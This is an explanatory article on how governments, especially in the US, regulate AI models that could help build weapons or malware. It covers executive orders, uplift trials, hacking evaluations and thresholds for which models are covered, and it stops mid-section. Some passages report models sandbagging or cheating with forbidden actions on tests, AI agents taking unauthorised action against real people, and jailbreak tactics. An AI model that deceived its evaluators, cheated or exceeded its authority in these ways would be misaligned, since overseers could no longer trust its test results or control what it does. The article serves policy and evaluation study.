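# Government Limits on AI Capabilities That Help Build Weapons and Malware

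## What governments are trying to limit, and how they came to it

Governments use laws, orders and agreements to try to keep advanced AI models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. The United States adopted reporting requirements by executive order in October 2023, dropped them in January 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic decided that one of its models was too skilled at hacking for general release. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that impose duties on developers, and China has its own rules.

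### The help that governments worry about

Governments are concerned about models that give real help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained an early legal definition. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well, or that someone could easily alter to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and escaping human control through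 deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added protections against misuse, which is sensible because the model keeps the underlying ability and the protections can fail.

Such help is usually called *uplift*, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model can therefore contain a lot of information about pathogens and still give little uplift. For example, a novice who keeps failing at a laboratory procedure gains almost nothing from a model that recites the textbook chapter, since they could have borrowed the book. They gain much more if the model can work out the mistake from a description of the failed result and explain how to correct it.

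An AI model can do much more of the work of hacking than of building a weapon. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and some manual skill, so governments have other places to intervene. Biden's order, for example, also dealt with companies that sell made-to-order DNA and can screen what their customers buy. In hacking, a model that can run software may find the flaw, write the attack and test it without help.

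Most of the worry is about *frontier models*, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that this benchmark moves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model in April 2026, but it will stop being one as its competitors improve. The paper also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of such models into three groups: deliberate misuse, malfunction (including loss of control), and effects on society as a whole, such as mass job losses. Limits on capabilities that help build weapons and malware address the first group.

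*Consumer harm* is a separate category, meaning injury to ordinary users, as when a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose for a medicine. Biden's order covered fraud, discrimination and privacy as well as weapons. The 2026 order that succeeded it is much narrower, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety towards AI security between the two orders.

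### Four things a government can limit

A government that wants to reduce uplift can limit who builds a model, whether the developer releases it, which users may have it, and what they may do with it.

American governments have been reluctant to limit the *building* of models at home. Under Biden's order, companies had to report what they were training but could continue training it. Foreign developers face more of an obstacle because the United States restricts sales of the advanced chips used to train models. It does so through *export control*, a legal power to require permission before a technology goes abroad or reaches foreign nationals. A chipmaker, for instance, may need the Commerce Department's permission to ship its best processors to a buyer in China.

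With *release*, much depends on the form the release takes. Many leading American models run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send in their requests, so the developer can still change the model or withdraw it. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. Once people have copied a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their own machines, DeepSeek can no longer call it back or control what they do with it. Governments have two main tools at this stage:

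- *Pre-release review* is government testing of a model before its developer releases it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made early agreements of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it received major new models before and after their public release.
- *Licensing* is a rule under which a model may not be released or transferred without government permission. Medicines work this way in the United States: a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

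A reviewer who finds something alarming can warn the developer and hope. A licensing authority can refuse.

Limits on *users* keep the model available but restrict who can use it. A *trusted partner* is an organisation allowed to use a restricted model before, or instead of, the general public. The bank JPMorganChase became one in April 2026, when Anthropic let it use Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Export controls can also limit users, because they cover foreign nationals as well as foreign countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models.

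Limits on *use* are the oldest kind, because breaking into a computer was a crime long before AI models could help with it. President Donald Trump's June 2026 order told the Attorney General to give priority to cases in which people use AI to break into computers. The law firm Linklaters (2026) notes that the order creates no new offences. Developers also limit use through *safeguards*, which are the training, filters and account checks that keep a model from giving dangerous help. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it routed suspicious requests to an earlier model, as Masnick (2026) describes on the technology blog Techdirt. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user who is refused attack code might get it by saying the request is homework for a security course.

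The earlier a government intervenes, the more harm it can prevent, but the more benefit it gives up. This tradeoff is especially difficult with hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. A ban on building Mythos would also have prevented people from using it to fix software. Prosecuting people after an attack barely burdens legitimate users, but it does little against attackers whom the police cannot identify or reach. Limits on release and on who may use a model fall between these two approaches, which is why most of the American debate in 2026 has been about them. The two limits also depend on each other, because restricting a model to approved users does little once anyone can download its parameters.

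"Access" can mean either a developer's freedom to build AI or a user's freedom to use a finished model, and confusing the two can spoil an argument. The White House meant the first when it wrote about denying foreign adversaries access to computing power in its July 2025 strategy, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). CNBC meant the second in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reported in July 2026 that officials had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A rule can leave developers free to build whatever they like and still keep nearly everyone from using the result. Someone who objects that "limits on access" will make the United States lose its lead over China may therefore be right about limits on building but wrong about a short delay for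 some users, or the other way round.

### Reporting duties and their repeal

Biden based the reporting part of Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model, or showed an intention to, had to tell the government about their training activities and how they protected them from intruders, and about who owned and held the model's parameters and how those were secured. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Until NIST had written guidance for such tests, companies were to report any results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

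Until the Commerce Department worked out a better test, the order applied the duty to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field. Owners of computing clusters had to report those with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or a little under twelve days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

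Under these provisions, a company had to report its test results to the government, but it did not need the government's approval to release the model. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security to study which models might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and to recommend ways to regulate their training, deployment, publication or use. This work could have led to stronger rules, and Trump's advisers later complained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

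Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's administration had also founded a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). CAISI sits within NIST and tests the most advanced American and foreign models, in part to assess whether they raise the risk of cyberattacks or of biological or chemical weapons.

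The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. Its main purpose was to speed up AI, and the White House left the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". A short passage on national security near the end of AGORA's copy recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". One reason was that American companies were ahead, so the dangers in their models would show what foreign adversaries were likely to have soon. Companies no longer had any federal duty to report. The weakness of that arrangement was already visible in NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service observes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for a public account of the tests.

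The 2025 plan was stricter about synthetic DNA than Biden's order. Biden had wanted federally funded researchers to buy it only from suppliers that screened their orders, and had suggested that a supplier's own attestation might be enough. The plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. The administration was willing to regulate the supply of biological material, but it still did not regulate AI models.

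In other areas, the administration continued to remove rules. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to counter state AI regulation and March 2026 recommendations to Congress for a single federal approach.

### Mythos and the return to oversight

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks it had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers do not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27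 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The model did nearly all of this work without human steering.

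Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before other developers produced models with similar capabilities. No law required Anthropic to do this. Masnick was unsure how much of the announcement was caution and how much was marketing, and reported that people in the industry found the tool useful but "not magical".

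Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see models first without any power to block them. Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, seemed to want something much stronger, effectively a licensing system. He spoke of models being "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

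Some of this work probably began before Mythos. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a security framework was in the works before the model appeared, with the Pentagon in charge of testing AI for use by federal, state and local government. The broader idea of reviewing models before companies sell them to anyone gained ground only after April.

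On 2 June Trump signed the milder version, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which sets up voluntary review and rules out mandatory licensing. It also introduces the *covered frontier model*, a model that the government designates because its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Mythos Preview is the obvious example of what the drafters had in mind, although the tests are secret. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". He was about half right, because the new review differs from Biden's compulsory reporting duty, which extended to biological weapons. The 2026 review is voluntary and limited to hacking, but it gives officials the model itself and not only the developer's account of it.

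The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It then reached a voluntary accord with six companies, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A new task force and a timetable for the accord followed. Gold (2026) covers the task force in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

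| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an AI order | O'Brien |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shuts off access | Center for American Progress; Masnick |
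| 26 June | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request | Center for American Progress |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Center for American Progress |
| August | The administration finalises its voluntary testing framework and keeps it unpublished | CBS News |
| Late September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord | Duball |
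| Mid-October | The White House's AI task force adopts its charter | Gold |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord's commitments | Stan |

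## Showing that a model gives dangerous help

Before a government restricts a model for helping attackers, it needs evidence that the model helps them. A high test score is only part of that evidence, because uplift, the added ability a model gives people, also depends on what they could do without it. In biology, researchers have measured uplift directly by putting novices in a laboratory and giving half of them access to AI models. In hacking, evaluators mostly let the model attack by itself and infer how much it would help a person.

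### How an evaluator measures uplift

The evaluator first chooses what kind of attacker to imitate. Someone with no laboratory experience needs different help from a professional virologist, and a model may be useful to only one of them. Most published trials use novices, because a common fear is that AI will increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. But an expert with a model may be more dangerous, because the expert starts much closer to success.

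Someone with almost any model looks dangerous compared with a person who has no tools, so internet search is a fairer baseline. For a decision about releasing a new model, the best baseline is often an older model, because attackers already have it. A new model can give a large uplift over internet search but hardly any over a model that people downloaded last year.

The task should be hard enough that most people fail without help, and it should resemble a step that stops real attackers. Biologists can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they substitute a safer procedure that needs similar skills. Hacking tests often take place on a *cyber range*, a simulated network of machines for practicing attacks.

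The evaluator then runs the model with its safeguards off and with them on. The first test shows what the model can do, which matters if someone steals, jailbreaks or downloads it, and the second shows what an ordinary user can get. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the hacking ability of American models with their outer safeguards off, and counted refusals with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop *exploits* (working attacks on software flaws) without stating a criminal purpose. Its refusals give limited protection, because people who run their own copy can remove them.

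A refusal rate can also be misleading when the developer controls the model, because an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

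Finally, someone has to judge what the result means for real attacks, which is the least scientific step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently thought that other obstacles would remain. Their guess is reasonable, but no experiment can check it.

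Developers judge whether a model gives dangerous help by setting thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. In August 2026, the company wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. A developer that acts on "cannot rule out" takes precautions unless the evidence is reassuring, while a regulator that must prove danger before acting might not act on the same evidence.

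### How many people a trial needs

In an invented example, 2% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 5% complete it with a model as well. The uplift is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points, or 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times. If 1,000 people try, the expected number of successes rises by 30, from 20 to 50. If only ten people try, it rises by 0.3. Evaluators can therefore infer little about risk from the multiple unless they have some idea of the starting rate and the number of people trying.

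Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real (the power). The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

where 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 590 per group, or nearly 1,200 people altogether.

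Now suppose the researchers can afford only 75 people per group. They should expect one or two successes without the model and about four with it, and chance could easily produce or hide such a gap. By the same approximation, their power is about 17%, so they would miss a real 2.5-fold uplift roughly five times out of six. Smaller trials are even less informative. If ten novices try a task and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A finding of "no significant difference" in a trial like this mostly reflects the trial's small size. Readers can learn much more from the confidence interval, which is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

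### Biology: novices with and without models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

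Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with model access cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The 2.5-fold uplift in the invented example is just inside this range.

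The researchers had expected higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their finer measurements point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, the typical uplift was about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards to compensate for the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered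 in advance. The results are good evidence against a very large uplift for novices from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence that the uplift was zero.

Some of the difficulty came from using the models. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often produced wrong sequences for a task that involved choosing and assembling pieces of DNA. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text.

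Results differ greatly when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology questions and programming problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically each did one long task under one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

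Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, and several models appear in both, so differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The research non-profit METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in Active Site's laboratory also had o3, but nearly all of them failed to finish the core tasks. A government that relied only on question-and-answer scores would have overestimated how much these models helped beginners with laboratory work.

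A trial that tests only beginners could also underestimate the danger. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a method for cloning, a basic technique for copying DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, the model made the method 79 times as efficient. The experiments had no comparison group working without the model, so they did not measure uplift. But they suggest that people who already have a working laboratory could gain in ways that a trial of beginners would not detect.

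Developers have run uplift trials of their own. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic saw notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. They also point out that previous uplift studies had only perhaps eight to ten participants. A trial that small can detect a huge effect but cannot rule out a moderate one.

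The government results for biology are mostly about refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The comparison is therefore useful for judging safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the answers would help someone build a weapon.

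### Hacking: models that attack on their own

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published many of the most informative hacking tests. The simpler ones are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

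AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

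These tests have no control group of people working without the model. This matters less than in biology, because a person with no hacking skill may only need to start the attack. The tests are much less useful for measuring how much the model would help a skilled hacker.

CAISI, which tests American models under agreements with their developers, joined AISI in July to examine Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to make open-weight that month, so that anyone could download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 was tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. But Kimi K3 did complete the range The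 Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to solve it. A restricted American model therefore already provided less extra help with attacks of this kind than it had before.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and AISI expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, with no human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin mentions a misconfiguration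 among the test's caveats. Even so, the result answers much of the doubt AISI expressed in April about better-protected networks.

| Cyber range | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 attempts complete | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 steps on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
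| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 17 steps on average, 1 of 10 attempts complete | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt complete | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 finished runs complete | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs complete | Constantin |

The evaluation company Irregular compared successive OpenAI models on real software and hardware, which is less artificial than testing them on a range. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated that model only slightly above GPT-5.5. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was much larger. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, though neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

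AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

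### How far ahead Mythos was

Anthropic had called Mythos Preview a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker needs both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

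The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may be partly due to spending rather than the new model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. A proper comparison would give an old model and a new one the same code and budget, but Epoch AI found no public test that did this well.

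The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code, which allows a rough comparison with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Overall, Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that in finding them it was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

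This claim is more limited than Anthropic's, but it still supports some caution about release. Seven months is a useful head start for people repairing software. A government would have to decide quickly to make use of that time, and the interval of 3 to 13 months makes it hard to say how quickly.

### How the measurements go wrong

Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full abilities. In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. Its range tests allow up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. Results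 can also differ between versions of the same model. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once every good model scores near 100%, a test can no longer show which is better or by how much. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last years "are saturated in months". AISI's time-horizon suite had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI later reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months,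 according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. A regulator who saw only one of these two scores would be badly misled.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It may then behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, or deliberately do badly, which makes its abilities look weaker. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions in hacking challenges. Evaluators have to read the records of each attempt to see whether a success shows the intended skill, although a hacking model's ability to get around the rules is itself a concern.

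More realistic tests would reduce some of these errors, but they carry their own risks. AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to see what they can do. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The National Security Agency's benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot see how it works or look for mistakes in it.

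Success in a test may not lead to attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks had increased since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and AI made them faster and more persistent at lower cost. A test of whether a model can break into a difficult system would miss most of this uplift, because many attackers gain from being able to try thousands of easy ones.

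### Skills that help both sides

Almost every skill in the hacking tests is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves defenders as well as attackers. Even building an exploit has a legitimate purpose, because security teams often do it to check that a flaw is real. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search its own research platform for faulty settings, and found and fixed several real problems. The same is true in biology, where the cloning method that GPT-5 improved is a standard tool of protein engineering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies should weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess a model's risks.

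An equal improvement in skill may not help attackers and defenders equally. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist whose argument Martin summarises, thinks attackers will gain more because they can use AI more freely. An attacker can run a model on a stranger's network and ignore the damage, while a hospital that lets one change its own systems has to worry about breaking them. But defenders can see their own code and settings, and a fix by one software maker can protect millions of users. Which side gains more probably depends a great deal on how fast organisations install fixes, which a test of the model cannot measure.

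The available tests are also much better at measuring attack than defence. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only one is explicitly about defence. In that test, from Microsoft, models read reports about threats and write rules for detecting them. Officials can therefore measure how much better a new model is at exploiting flaws, but they have little comparable evidence about how many attacks it would help prevent.

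## Deciding which models are covered

Nobody could run tests like AISI's on every released model, so governments need a way to choose which models to cover. They can go by how much computing power was used to train a model, how much money its developer makes, or what the model can do, or they can pick models one at a time. The main American criterion has changed from computing power to measured hacking ability, while the European Union and California still rely on computing power.

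| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, presumed to pose "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
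| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Models that pass a classified hacking threshold | In force, voluntary for developers |

### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to run the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

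Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

This is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of California's, so the model is covered in the EU and not in California. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for any given token, and many large models use only a fraction of the total. If this model had a trillion parameters in total and someone used that number in the formula by mistake, the result would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the model would seem to be covered in California too. California also counts later fine-tuning, so the company would cross the state's threshold if it used another 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model after initial training.

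The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows how much a model will need before training it. The company can then work out which rules will apply, and officials do not have to test anything. Compute is also hard to fake, because a model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test would still have taken the same number of operations to train.

But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so more capable models fall under a fixed threshold every year. They can also copy some of a large model's skills at much lower cost by training a smaller model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*. Training compute also leaves out what users spend on running the model. Models did better in AISI's range tests when they had a larger budget, so the same model is more dangerous when the attacker has more money. A fixed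 threshold can also cover too much, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will pass it with models that are no longer remarkable.

The EU has tried to allow for these errors. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

### Developer revenue

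California's law applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires more of "large frontier developers," which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a report on their models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

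The main argument for a revenue test is the cost of compliance. A company that earns billions can afford a compliance department, while a start-up might have to take engineers off their work to comply. Revenue is also easy to check, and because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company can't avoid the extra duties by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

However, a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product, or a company that gives its models away, could train the most dangerous model in the world and still face only the lighter duties. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) targets "catastrophic risk", which includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.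 Neither compute nor revenue measures that risk directly.

### Measured capability

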